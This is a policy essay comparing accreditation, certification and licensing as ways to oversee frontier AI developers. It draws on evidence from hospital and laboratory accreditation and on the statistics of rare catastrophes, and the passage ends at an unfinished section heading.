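# Institutional accreditation as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

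## Accreditation, certification and licensing compared

In accreditation, an outside body periodically judges whether an organization as a whole meets published standards. Universities, hospitals and laboratories have been accredited for decades. The accreditor sends reviewers, usually from the same profession, and then grants, attaches conditions to or withdraws a status that students, patients, insurers and governments rely on. People who want closer oversight of frontier AI developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, have begun to consider such whole-organization reviews. Much of what could go wrong at these companies depends on how they test, guard and release their models, and a test of one finished model does not assess those practices.

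Certification and licensing are related to accreditation, and people use the three terms interchangeably in everyday speech. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, process or management system meets a specification. A licence is permission from the state to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The choice of term matters in AI policy because a company that fails a review may lose a mark of approval, a customer or the right to operate, depending on which instrument lawmakers meant.

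### A hospital, a coffee pot and a reactor

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, sends its surveyors unannounced. They follow the care of individual patients, read the hospital's documents, and watch and interview staff, according to The Joint Commission's *Accreditation Process Overview Fact Sheet*. They use their findings to judge the hospital as an organization. No law requires this review, and a hospital can operate without accreditation. Accreditation matters because it can qualify a hospital for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Hospitals normally qualify by passing a state agency's inspection, but accreditation from an approved body counts instead (Federal Register, 2022). A hospital that fails accreditation can therefore still seek a state inspection, but it must meet Medicare's minimum conditions to pass.

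The safety mark on the underside of a coffee pot comes from certification. A testing company checks samples of the pot against a published electrical standard and, if they pass, lets the manufacturer print the mark. The mark's value to a buyer depends on what the standard covers. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, also uses the example of a coffee pot, noting that a standard for the cord alone would give the buyer no information about the heating element. Even a complete standard for coffee pots doesn't cover whether the manufacturer is well run. The consequences of failing depend on who requires the mark. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires products used at work to meet safety requirements and recognizes private laboratories to check them, so a manufacturer without a mark can lose workplace customers. For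 pots used at home, the loss depends on what shops and insurers ask for.

A nuclear reactor needs a licence. In the United States, the applicant submits a safety analysis of the design and the site to a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and must show that it has the skill and money to run the plant. The agency's staff review the application before the reactor starts, and inspectors monitor the plant afterwards. An operator that loses its licence must shut the reactor down.

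| | Accreditation | Certification | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | A whole organization | A product, process or management system | An activity, and the applicant's fitness to carry it out |
| When | At entry, then every few years | Before sale or use, often with later checks | Before the activity starts, with inspection and renewal afterwards |
| On what evidence | A self-study, a site visit, interviews, records | Tests of samples, inspections, audits of procedures | The applicant's safety case and test data |
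| Who judges | An accreditor, usually private and often staffed by peers | A certifier independent of maker and buyer | A state agency |
| What refusal costs | The status, and any public money or trust that depends on it | The mark, and any customers who insist on it | The right to carry out the activity |
| Example | Hospital survey | Electrical safety mark | Reactor licence |

The distinctions in the table are less clear in practice. One common form of certification closely resembles accreditation because the certifier examines a management system, meaning the way an organization runs some part of its business. Carnahan and Phelps give ISO 27001, the international standard for information security, as one example. The auditor compares the organization's written policies and procedures with the standard, within a stated scope, and then checks that staff follow them. An accreditor examines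 more and, in a hospital, looks at the care itself as well as the system for managing it. But the difference is one of degree, and a broad enough certificate would be hard to tell from accreditation.

Most dangerous industries use several instruments at once. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration separately approves an aircraft's design, the factory system that builds it, and the airline that flies it. No single approval can replace the others, because a sound design does not protect passengers if the factory leaves out bolts or the airline skips maintenance. The agency calls each approval a "certificate", but the airline's is in substance a licence, because carrying passengers without it is illegal. In hospitals, likewise, the state licenses the doctors, the Joint Commission accredits the hospital, and certifiers test much of the equipment.

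Unlike a product test, a judgement on a whole organization can also hide a poor part. Accreditation of an entire university indicates that each part contributes to its objectives, "although not necessarily all at the same level of quality", according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation in the U.S*. American higher education deals with this by adding programmatic accreditation, in which specialist bodies review a law school or a medical course on its own.

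### Where accreditation gets its force

American accreditors have no legal control over the colleges they review, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States*. The country has no European-style education ministry, and accreditation developed as a private arrangement in which colleges examined one another. It became as important as it is now in 1965, when the Higher Education Act gave accreditors the job of vouching for the quality of the institutions where students spend federal aid. To take part in the federal grant and loan programmes, a college must have accreditation from an agency that the Department of Education recognizes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (2024).

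Recognition, a government's approval of an accreditor, gives the accreditor's private opinion legal effect. Under Medicare's equivalent, a hospital accredited by an approved body has "deemed status", which the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines as certification for Medicare based on that voluntary accreditation. The government approves each accreditation programme for at most six years at a time, under the eCFR's *Application and re-application procedures for national accrediting organizations*, and the accreditor has to show which of its standards matches each Medicare condition.

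Recognising accreditors lets a government influence thousands of institutions that its own staff never visit. The US Department of Education used this influence in a final rule of 29 October 2026, which takes effect in July 2027. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that accreditors will have to consider a college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and may not enforce diversity requirements that the Trump administration defines as illegal. The rule also makes it easier for new accreditors to start up. Until now an agency needed two years of activity before it could seek recognition; under the rule it can instead show, among other things, that it has standards, procedures and at least one applicant. So both the content of private standards and the number of private bodies competing to apply them depend a good deal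 on the government of the day.

### From standards to follow-up

Accreditors in different fields follow much the same sequence, which starts with setting standards. In American higher education, the accreditor writes these standards with the institutions it will judge. Accreditors there began as associations of colleges, and most of the people who knew what made a college sound worked at one.

The organization then conducts a self-study, measuring itself against each standard and collecting the evidence. At the Higher Learning Commission (HLC), a large American accreditor of colleges and universities, the institution writes an "Assurance Argument" and attaches supporting documents. The institution's staff can start adding material to the filing system two years before the review, according to HLC's *Standard and Open Pathways*. The self-study is a great deal of work for the organization,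 and it means that reviewers first learn about the organization from its own description.

Reviewers check that description through a site visit. At HLC, a team of peer reviewers reads the file, visits the campus and considers comments from students and local people. The Joint Commission's surveyors rely more on watching the work. Their visits are unannounced, so a hospital cannot prepare for a known date as a university can.

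After spending days with the staff, the team reports its findings but does not make the final decision. Joint Commission surveyors leave a preliminary summary when the survey ends, and the decision comes later. At HLC, peer reviewers evaluate the institution, and a decision-making body within the commission acts on their evaluation.

Accreditors usually have options between full approval and denial. The Joint Commission can issue decisions of accreditation, accreditation with a follow-up survey, limited temporary accreditation, preliminary denial or denial. The Higher Learning Commission can put a college on Notice (a sanction), send reviewers back for a visit focused on one problem, or move the college to a stricter review track. Accreditors mostly rely on these intermediate steps in routine oversight because they can press an institution to fix problems without destroying it.

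Follow-up lasts until the next full review, when the cycle begins again. During this time, the accreditor monitors whether the organization has corrected its faults and still meets the standards. If a hospital accreditor's surveyors find a danger serious enough to count as "immediate jeopardy", the accreditor must tell the federal agency that runs Medicare within two business days. If it revokes a hospital's accreditation, it must report this within three business days.

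Accreditation cycles vary in length. HLC uses a ten-year cycle, with reviews in years four and ten. Colleges on its Standard Pathway, which include newer members and those with recent sanctions, receive a campus visit both times. On the Open Pathway, for institutions in better standing, the year-four review usually happens online, and since September 2025 some colleges may replace it with a project on student success. A university with a good record can therefore go a decade between full campus visits. Federal rules require accreditors to resurvey hospitals, unannounced, no later than 36 months after the previous accreditation took effect. For laboratories the interval is two years, according to The Joint Commission's *Joint Commission FAQs*. The rules themselves don't derive these intervals from a theory of risk, but the order makes sense because a laboratory error can harm a patient the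 same day, whereas the harm from a weak curriculum builds slowly.

### Two meanings of one word

Engineers and trade regulators use "accreditation" in a different sense. Their standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published by two international standards bodies. It classifies statements of conformity by who makes them. A declaration is a manufacturer's statement about its own product, while certification is a statement about the product by an independent third party. Accreditation is a special case in which the third party attests that a body that tests, inspects or certifies is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

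As these terms are used here, a laboratory or certifier checks a product, such as a coffee pot. An accreditation body checks the laboratory or certifier and never examines the product itself.

In education and health care, the accreditor assesses the institution directly, with no certification body in between. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the Joint Commission's decision on a hospital would count as certification, because a third party can certify an organization, but hospitals call it accreditation. Testing laboratories are the only case that fits both usages, because a laboratory is an organization with staff, equipment and management whose business is checking other things.

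Most AI proposals that mention accreditation use the word in the engineers' sense, meaning that they would accredit auditors but not developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent example. It proposes private auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information, accredited through a "Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program". Above that program would be a body that oversees the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

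Those auditors would nonetheless do work similar to a hospital surveyor's. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine the company as a whole, including its information security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The auditors would measure the company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Unlike accreditation, the audit would produce a report with a stated level of assurance, and the developer would hold no status that the auditor could put on probation or take away. Brundage and colleagues look to other sources of pressure, such as government purchasing rules that would require an audit. If a large enough buyer refused to deal with a company that had a bad report, the practical effect would be closer to that of losing accreditation.

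### Frontier AI developers and the first proposals

"Frontier" has no settled definition. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. An earlier white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Under the first definition, a company that stops improving its models drops out of scope within a year or so, however dangerous those models remain, while under the second, the number of companies in scope can only grow as the technology spreads. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested the amount of computing power used in training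 as a first rough test.

Under either definition, the group is tiny by the standards of accreditation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead it, and only a few others, including xAI, Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, have trained models close enough to theirs to qualify or nearly qualify. Brundage and colleagues narrow the group further by focusing on companies that don't release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. In American higher education, a single umbrella organization, the Council for Higher Education Accreditation, covered more than 1,800 institutions and 64 accreditors (CHEA 2024).

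Several of these companies have published frontier AI frameworks, which are their own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A framework typically lists the abilities that would worry the company, how it tests for them, and the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model that has them. It resembles a hospital's internal safety manual more than an accreditor's standards, because the company writes the rules it has to follow and can change them.

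In 2023, many who thought self-regulation inadequate turned first to licensing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the industry, told Congress that AI needed something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues were more tentative. They thought voluntary certification would help but would probably fall short without government backing. As stronger options, they offered a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, or a licence requirement for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them.

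*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives the clearest account of how such licences might have worked. Smith divided the making of a frontier model into the computing cluster, the training and the release, and showed how each could need its own licence. For example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The argument for starting before release is that a model could be stolen from a poorly defended cluster during training, and no rule about release could then control it.

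*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) objects to the FDA comparison. It describes the FDA's method as "approval regulation", in which the state makes a firm run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. This works for medicines because the product is an identifiable molecule, the regulator can see that a trial is under way, and most of the harms to look for are known, including liver damage, for which there are good statistics. With frontier AI, it is hard to say what the product is, many different actors are involved, and some of the possible harms are so poorly understood that nobody can put a probability on them.

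Carpenter and Ezell still think regulators might work towards licensing as they learn. One of their own conditions arguably favours it for frontier AI, since they suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms. The objection applies most strongly to judging a model once, before release, and less to licensing the company or reviewing how it works.

Smith favoured licensing but acknowledged that machine learning expertise was in companies and universities and lacking in the federal government. Later proposals have relied on private reviewers partly for that reason. Brundage and colleagues argue that with an industry of independent auditors, the public would not have to trust companies to assess their own work or rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Some laws and bills now take a similar approach, in which the state licenses or designates private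 assessors called independent verification organizations.

The change is more in emphasis than in conviction. Anderljung and Brundage worked on both the 2023 paper and the 2026 one. The earlier paper already called for outside experts to examine models, and the later one presents auditing as a complement to regulation. It also sets a condition familiar from accreditation, that auditors need meaningful safety and security standards to audit against and companies need strong reasons to comply with them.

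## Written standards and what they achieved in hospitals

Hospitals have worked to written standards for more than a century, and researchers have tested the results more often than in most fields that use accreditation. The studies agree that hospitals learn to meet the standards, but it is much less clear that their patients do better.

### What a standard can measure

In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian divided measures of medical quality into structure, process and outcome, and the division is still in use. Structure is what a hospital has, such as qualified nurses or a sprinkler system. Process is what its staff do, for example whether they check a patient's identity before giving a drug. Outcome is what happens to the patients, including how many die within 30 days of admission.

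If a patient's heart stops on a ward, a structure standard would require working resuscitation equipment nearby. A process standard might apply hours earlier. For example, the Joint Commission requires hospitals to develop and use written criteria for the early signs that a patient is getting worse, and adds "Documentation is required." An outcome measure would be the share of cardiac arrest patients who leave the hospital alive.

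Surveyors who visit for a few days can check a hospital's equipment and procedures directly. They can open the equipment trolley, read the criteria and ask a nurse to explain them. Survival is harder to judge. A small hospital may see only a handful of cardiac arrests a year, so its survival rate depends heavily on luck, and a hospital with sicker patients will lose more of them however good its care is. Holding hospitals to standards for equipment and procedures also seems fairer, because they have more control over these than over who survives.

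Written standards rest on the assumption that the right structures and processes lead to better outcomes. The evidence for this is strong for hand-washing but patchy for many other requirements. *The standard of healthcare accreditation standards* (2012), a review of the research behind such requirements, found that some were associated with fewer infections or shorter hospital stays, while others had no apparent effect on the care they were supposed to improve.

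### From one page to 750

Ernest Amory Codman, a Massachusetts surgeon who helped start hospital accreditation, argued from about 1911 that hospitals should record the "end result" of each patient's treatment and classify their errors. According to *The evolution of quality in healthcare*, he helped persuade members of the American College of Surgeons, a professional body, to start setting minimum standards for hospitals in 1917. The College's regents adopted the first standards document on 20 December 1919, as the College records in *The “Minimum Standard” Document*.

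The standard fitted on one page and dealt mainly with structure and process. A hospital needed an organized staff of licensed doctors who met regularly to review their cases. It also needed complete patient records, a laboratory and X-ray equipment. It did not have to achieve any particular level of results.

Even so, only 89 of 692 hospitals with 100 or more beds had met this simple standard. Kanavel, a surgeon, called that "astounding" in a 1931 address to the American College of Surgeons. When 87% of large hospitals lack such basics, a short list of requirements can probably do a lot of good.

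The list of standards then grew from one page to an 18-page manual, then to 152 pages in 1970 and 750 in 2012, according to a timeline from the American College of Surgeons. By 2012 the College had long since handed the work to the Joint Commission, which it founded with other medical and hospital associations in 1951.

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it gave deemed status by law to hospitals that the Joint Commission accredited, so the new programme did not have to inspect thousands of hospitals before paying them. This also left the government with little control over the Commission, because only Congress could change its status, while the agency that runs Medicare could put other accreditors on probation or withdraw their recognition. Congress ended this privilege in 2008, and the Commission now has to apply for recognition like its competitors.

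### Accreditation as proof of compliance

Four years earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had examined whether accreditation was good evidence that a hospital met Medicare's conditions. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) used a sample of 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had surveyed shortly after the Joint Commission did, between 2000 and 2002. The state inspectors found that 157 of the hospitals failed at least one of Medicare's conditions. The Joint Commission had found no comparable problem at 123 of those 157, or 78%.

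About half of the missed deficiencies concerned the building. At one Alabama hospital, several exits had no emergency lighting, and the fire alarms and extinguishers had not received all their required annual inspections. State agencies generally surveyed fire safety separately, whereas the Joint Commission relied on the hospital's self-assessment, a building tour and whatever else its surveyors noticed. The rest of the missed deficiencies concerned care. At a Texas hospital, the Commission's surveyors missed that nurses were not preparing and giving drugs as the law required.

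The Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, called the findings misleading and told American Medical News (2004) that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements. His figure and GAO's are both correct. State inspectors checked about 11,000 requirements across the 500 hospitals and found 241 failures, or roughly 2%. But the 98% measures the hospitals' compliance, not the performance of the accreditor, which GAO was examining. The figure would have been the same if the accreditor had approved every hospital without visiting any of them.

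Medicare's measure of accreditors had a related flaw. It divided the number of deficient hospitals the accreditor missed by the total number of hospitals sampled, and a result of 20% or more triggered a review of the accreditor's recognition. In this sample, the result was 123 out of 500, or about 25%. But if fewer than a fifth of the hospitals had been deficient, an accreditor could have missed every deficient one and stayed below the threshold.

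The 78% figure is also unreliable because state inspectors were inconsistent. They found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their surveys in California, Illinois and Ohio, in less than 10% in Florida and New York, and in none in Louisiana. Hospitals are unlikely to differ that much between states. GAO also focused on problems the Joint Commission missed and left out those that only the Joint Commission's surveyors found. The comparison therefore shows that two sets of inspectors with similar rules often reached different verdicts on the same hospital, and that accreditation was weaker proof of compliance than the law presumed.

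### A randomized trial in South Africa

Better inspection would help patients only if meeting the standards helps them. A trial that assigns hospitals at random tests this better than a comparison of accredited hospitals with others, because hospitals that seek accreditation may already be better run. The South African province of KwaZulu-Natal made such a trial possible in 1998, when it hired COHSASA, a private non-profit accreditor, to work with its public hospitals.

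*The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) reports a study of 20 randomly selected hospitals. Ten started COHSASA's accreditation programme immediately, and ten waited about two years and served as controls. COHSASA measured each hospital in the programme against about 6,000 criteria, reported the failings to its staff and sent facilitators to help fix them. A separate research team measured eight indicators of quality in both groups by interviewing nurses and patients, reviewing medical records and checking the wards.

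| | Hospitals in the programme, before and after | Control hospitals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **COHSASA's standards** | | |
| All criteria met | 48% → 78% | 43% → 43% |
| Critical criteria met | 38% → 76% | 37% → 38% |
| Infection control criteria met | 45% → 88% | 39% → 42% |
| Pharmacy criteria met | 41% → 75% | 42% → 38% |
| **The research team's measurements** | | |
| Wards with soap | 42% → 44% | 36% → 35% |
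| Patients' medication education (score out of 100) | 43 → 43 | 42 → 40 |
| Completeness of medical records (score out of 100) | 47 → 49 | 49 → 45 |
| Labelling of drugs on wards (score out of 100) | 66 → 82 | 46 → 50 |
| Nurses' view of quality and teamwork (score out of 100) | 59 → 61 | 61 → 57 |

Compliance rose by 30 percentage points more in the programme group than in the control group. Across the eight quality indicators, the programme group's median advantage was 2.4 points. Only the effect on nurses' opinions was statistically significant, and even that calls for some caution, because eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one such result when nothing has changed.

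Hospitals nearly doubled their scores on infection control, but more than half of their wards still had no soap. This looks a lot like box-ticking, in which an organization meets the letter of a standard without changing what the standard was meant to improve. The explanation may be more innocent. These hospitals were short of money and staff and were coping with a growing AIDS epidemic, and managers could write an infection policy even if they had no budget for soap. Salmon and colleagues suspected that hospitals began with the standards that needed no effort from doctors, such as writing job descriptions and posting procedures.

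The trial was too small and too short to be conclusive. The researchers had based its size on an expected rise of about 25 points in compliance, but patient satisfaction started at 87% and could not rise that much. Drug labelling improved by 12 points relative to the controls, which would matter on a ward, but with so few hospitals the researchers could not rule out chance. Only about nine months separated the two rounds of quality measurements, and the first round came some ten months after the programme's baseline survey, so the study may have missed early gains. In a commentary published with the results, COHSASA's chief executive blamed poor timing and planning of the data collection. But the one hospital that reached full accreditation during the study also showed no significant improvement in the indicators.

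The researchers had also planned to compare newborn deaths, but the hospitals recorded them too differently and often transferred babies soon after birth. They dropped surgical infections as a measure because only nine of the hospitals regularly performed surgery. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether accreditation saves lives. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (2015) found no other study that met its criteria.

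### Four million American admissions

The largest body of evidence on deaths comes from American billing records. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had chosen inspection by a state agency. The study used 4.2 million Medicare admissions and adjusted for the patients' age and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, location and teaching status.

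Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.03) because the researchers had set a stricter threshold than usual, 0.0125, to account for examining several outcomes. Among patients who had one of six types of surgery, 2.4% died in each group. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, 22.4% against 23.2%, but patients rated them slightly lower, at 3.2 stars out of five against 3.4. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on overall deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors. *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care* (Kato and Zikos, 2022), which compared 2,764 hospitals, also found few differences between accreditors.

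Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", which is stronger than their results support. The confidence interval for the difference in mortality among medical patients ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points in favour of accredited hospitals. A true difference of 0.4 points would mean one fewer death for every 250 patients, which is not trivial for something most American hospitals already do.

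The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. His reply appeared in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, but he was speaking for himself and not for the College. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large teaching hospitals take the sickest patients, and billing records do not show how sick a patient was on arrival. Four of the six operations are rare in small hospitals, so the equal death rates after surgery mostly reflected hip replacements.

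This objection is serious because only four state-inspected hospitals had 400 beds or more, compared with 403 accredited by the Joint Commission, and no statistical adjustment can do much with so little overlap. But Pellegrini then applied the 0.4-point difference to three million patients and credited accreditation with 12,000 fewer deaths, a figure that depends on the comparison Pellegrini rejects in the rest of the article. Sicker patients at accredited hospitals would hide a benefit of accreditation, but those hospitals' greater wealth could also create the appearance of one.

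The study also doesn't show what would happen to hospitals with no outside review. The state-inspected hospitals had to meet the same Medicare conditions and were inspected too, so Lam and colleagues were comparing two kinds of outside review.

The wider literature is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) reviewed 24 studies of clinical outcomes and counted 15 with positive effects, five with no effect and none that was negative overall. Many of these studies have the weakness that the South African trial avoided. Several of the mortality studies compared hospitals with high and low compliance, and good management could explain both high compliance and low mortality. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reported fewer deaths from heart attack and stroke after South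 Korean hospitals gained accreditation, but treatment for both conditions has been improving for decades. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that accredited hospitals performed better on 16 measures of care, but these measured processes rather than outcomes, and most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission.

### Denmark and the Joint Commission cut back

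Denmark abandoned hospital accreditation despite producing some of the more encouraging mortality figures. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that Danish patients were less likely to die within 30 days in hospitals that complied closely with the national standards, but just as likely to be readmitted. Another Danish study, which Lam and colleagues cite, found that accreditation brought no larger improvement in care for stroke, heart failure or ulcers. In 2015, after complaints that staff spent too much time on documentation, the Danish government decided to phase out accreditation of public hospitals and steer them by a short list of national goals instead. Because the decision was as much about this burden as about accreditation's effect, it doesn't settle whether accreditation had helped patients.

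The Joint Commission still accredits hospitals but has shortened its list of requirements. In June 2025 it announced that it was removing 714 requirements from its hospital programme, after cutting 400 across its programmes two years earlier (Joint Commission, 2025). The law firm Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul* puts the total at 1,551 before the change and 774 after it. The new manual took effect in January 2026.

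Most of the cut came from merging requirements. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025), a training webinar for hospitals, explains that the Commission had used roughly ten requirements to cover one Medicare rule and would now use one. Three long requirements on testing and repairing medical equipment became a single sentence: "The hospital maintains essential equipment in safe operating condition." In Health Facilities Management's *Joint Commission shares more details about Accreditation 360*, a hospital engineering specialist said that everything previously counted as a deficiency would still count as one.

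The change may still matter, because a surveyor can tick off three detailed requirements but has to judge whether equipment is in "safe operating condition". That judgment makes it harder for a hospital to pass on paperwork alone, but it also makes surveyors more likely to disagree, as inspectors already did in GAO's sample.

The Joint Commission also says it wants to put more weight on outcomes. So far it is doing this mainly through optional certifications in maternity care, hip and knee surgery, spine surgery and heart care. Outcomes can be measured in these areas because hospitals treat many such patients and learn fairly soon how they fared.

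The hospital studies show that an accreditor can get organizations to do what it measures, but also that compliance scores can rise substantially with little visible change in what they are supposed to represent. The studies cannot show that the standards are useless, because the one randomized trial could have detected only large effects and the American studies lack a group of uninspected hospitals. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that deaths fall slightly during the week of an unannounced visit and then return to their usual level, so surveys may also affect care itself.

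### Rare catastrophes and the rule of three

Researchers can study whether hospital accreditation saves lives because there are many patient deaths to analyze. Roughly 300,000 of the medical patients in Lam and colleagues' data died within 30 days. An accreditor of frontier AI developers would try to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack that kills thousands of people with a model's help. If such events are rare, the absence of one is very weak evidence that the standards work.

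A standard piece of statistics, the rule of three, shows how weak. Suppose that ten accredited developers operate for three years without a catastrophe, which makes 30 developer-years. Suppose also that each developer-year carries the same probability of catastrophe, *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 30 times, or (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

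(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.095

The shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here it gives 3/30, or 10%.

Three years without a catastrophe at ten developers cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, a risk of about 10% per developer per year, which would mean an average of one catastrophe a year across the ten. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't establish that, and it would look the same if none of the ten had been accredited. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 developer-years, or three decades without a catastrophe at any of the ten, and lowering it to 0.1% would take three centuries.

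Comparing accredited developers with others would be harder still. If each group had five developers and went three years without an incident, the upper bound on the annual incident rate would be nearly 20% for both, and there would be no way to tell the groups apart.

Even these bounds are optimistic. AI developers use similar methods and copy one another, so a flaw at one company is likely to exist at others. Thirty developer-years therefore provide less information than 30 independent trials. The models also change quickly, and three safe years with older models are poor evidence about a much more capable one.

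An accreditor could instead count more frequent events, such as security breaches or failures of a model's safeguards in testing. This would supply usable numbers, but someone would still have to show that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of catastrophe, and that link might be no stronger than the one between infection control scores and soap. Standards for AI developers will therefore have to rest on the reasoning behind each requirement and on direct tests of whether the safeguards work. A high compliance score and several years without a catastrophe would not show that the standards prevent catastrophes.

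## Inspecting the work in laboratories and hospitals

A written standard helps only if the accreditor can find out what staff do on an ordinary day. If a standard requires a laboratory to store blood samples at −20 °C, a reviewer can read the freezer's temperature log, ask a technician what happens when the alarm sounds, or check the thermometer during a visit. The reviewer can also send the laboratory a sample whose correct result is already known and see whether the laboratory reports that result.

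Reviewers can check a log quickly, and it covers months when no visitor was present, but the people under review wrote it. An interview might reveal that nobody on the night shift has read the alarm procedure. Staff can rehearse for interviews, though, and hospitals often train theirs in "survey readiness", according to AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers. Interviews probably work better when the reviewer chooses whom to interview and no manager is in the room.

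An announced visit lets the laboratory make the right people and records available, but also gives it time to repair a faulty freezer and fill gaps in the log. An unannounced visit removes that time, although staff still know about the inspection once the reviewers arrive. A sample with a known answer tests the freezer, the technician and the instrument together, without relying on anyone's description of them. If the result is wrong, the reviewer still needs the log and interviews to find out why.

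### Hospital deaths during survey weeks

Researchers can use the Joint Commission's unannounced surveys to measure how much the presence of inspectors changes an organization's work. Barnett and colleagues used 2008–2012 data from 1,984 hospitals to compare Medicare patients admitted during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Hospitals could not choose the week, so the two groups should have been alike, and their ages, illnesses and procedures were similar.

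Of the 244,787 patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, which only just excludes zero. The researchers therefore shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks.

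The improvement was temporary, and the hospitals had the same buildings and equipment throughout, which implies that in normal weeks they were doing slightly worse than they could. It also implies that surveyors see better care than most patients get, even when the visit is a surprise. A reviewer who stayed for months might see more typical behaviour.

It is less clear what the staff did differently. Infections with *C. difficile*, deaths from cardiac arrest and the study's other safety measures did not change significantly, although surveyors pay close attention to infection control and patient safety. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article from Harvard Medical School, reports that the researchers suspect doctors and nurses were more alert. If so, the surveyors' presence helped more than their checklist did. Healthcare Dive reported an estimate that year-round vigilance at large teaching hospitals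 could prevent 3,600 deaths. One of the researchers called a survey "an enormous fire drill", and the estimate assumes staff can sustain that effort for a year.

### What a laboratory assessor checks

Testing laboratories seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for their competence. The accreditation covers a defined list of tests, called the scope. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water is not accredited to measure lead in paint until an assessor has examined that work too.

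For the tests in the scope, assessors check whether the laboratory has shown that its methods work, trained its staff and calibrated its instruments against recognized references. They also check how it handles samples, complaints and mistakes, how it guards against pressure from customers, and whether it knows how uncertain its measurements are. An assessor typically watches a technician carry out a test, then traces a finished report back through the records to the day the sample arrived. Under the standard, laboratories should also compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can, usually through proficiency tests.

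American medical laboratories come under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which Congress passed in response to a scandal over Pap smears. In this test, a technician checks cells from the cervix under a microscope for abnormalities. If the technician misses them, a woman with early cancer is told she is healthy. *Evolution of Pathological Techniques for the Screening of Cervical Cancer* recounts how Walt Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* reported on technicians with gruelling workloads and laboratories with high rates of missed cases. The CLIA regulations limit each technician to 100 slides a day.

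A 1967 law covered only laboratories that tested samples across state lines. Other laboratories came under Medicare's rules, which left the grading of proficiency tests to the states, so the same score could bring a penalty in one state and none in another. A 1988 law covers nearly all laboratories that test patients, and Peterson and Gaensslen (2001) count about 150,000 under it in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*. A House committee wanted proficiency testing to be the "central element" in judging these laboratories because it measures actual results.

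Proficiency testing was awkward to apply to Pap smears. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, professional bodies objected that the federal test graded individuals when it should have graded laboratories. They also wanted stricter checks on the slides used in the test. Experts can disagree about a borderline smear, and the test results are unreliable if the answer key is wrong.

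### How a proficiency test works

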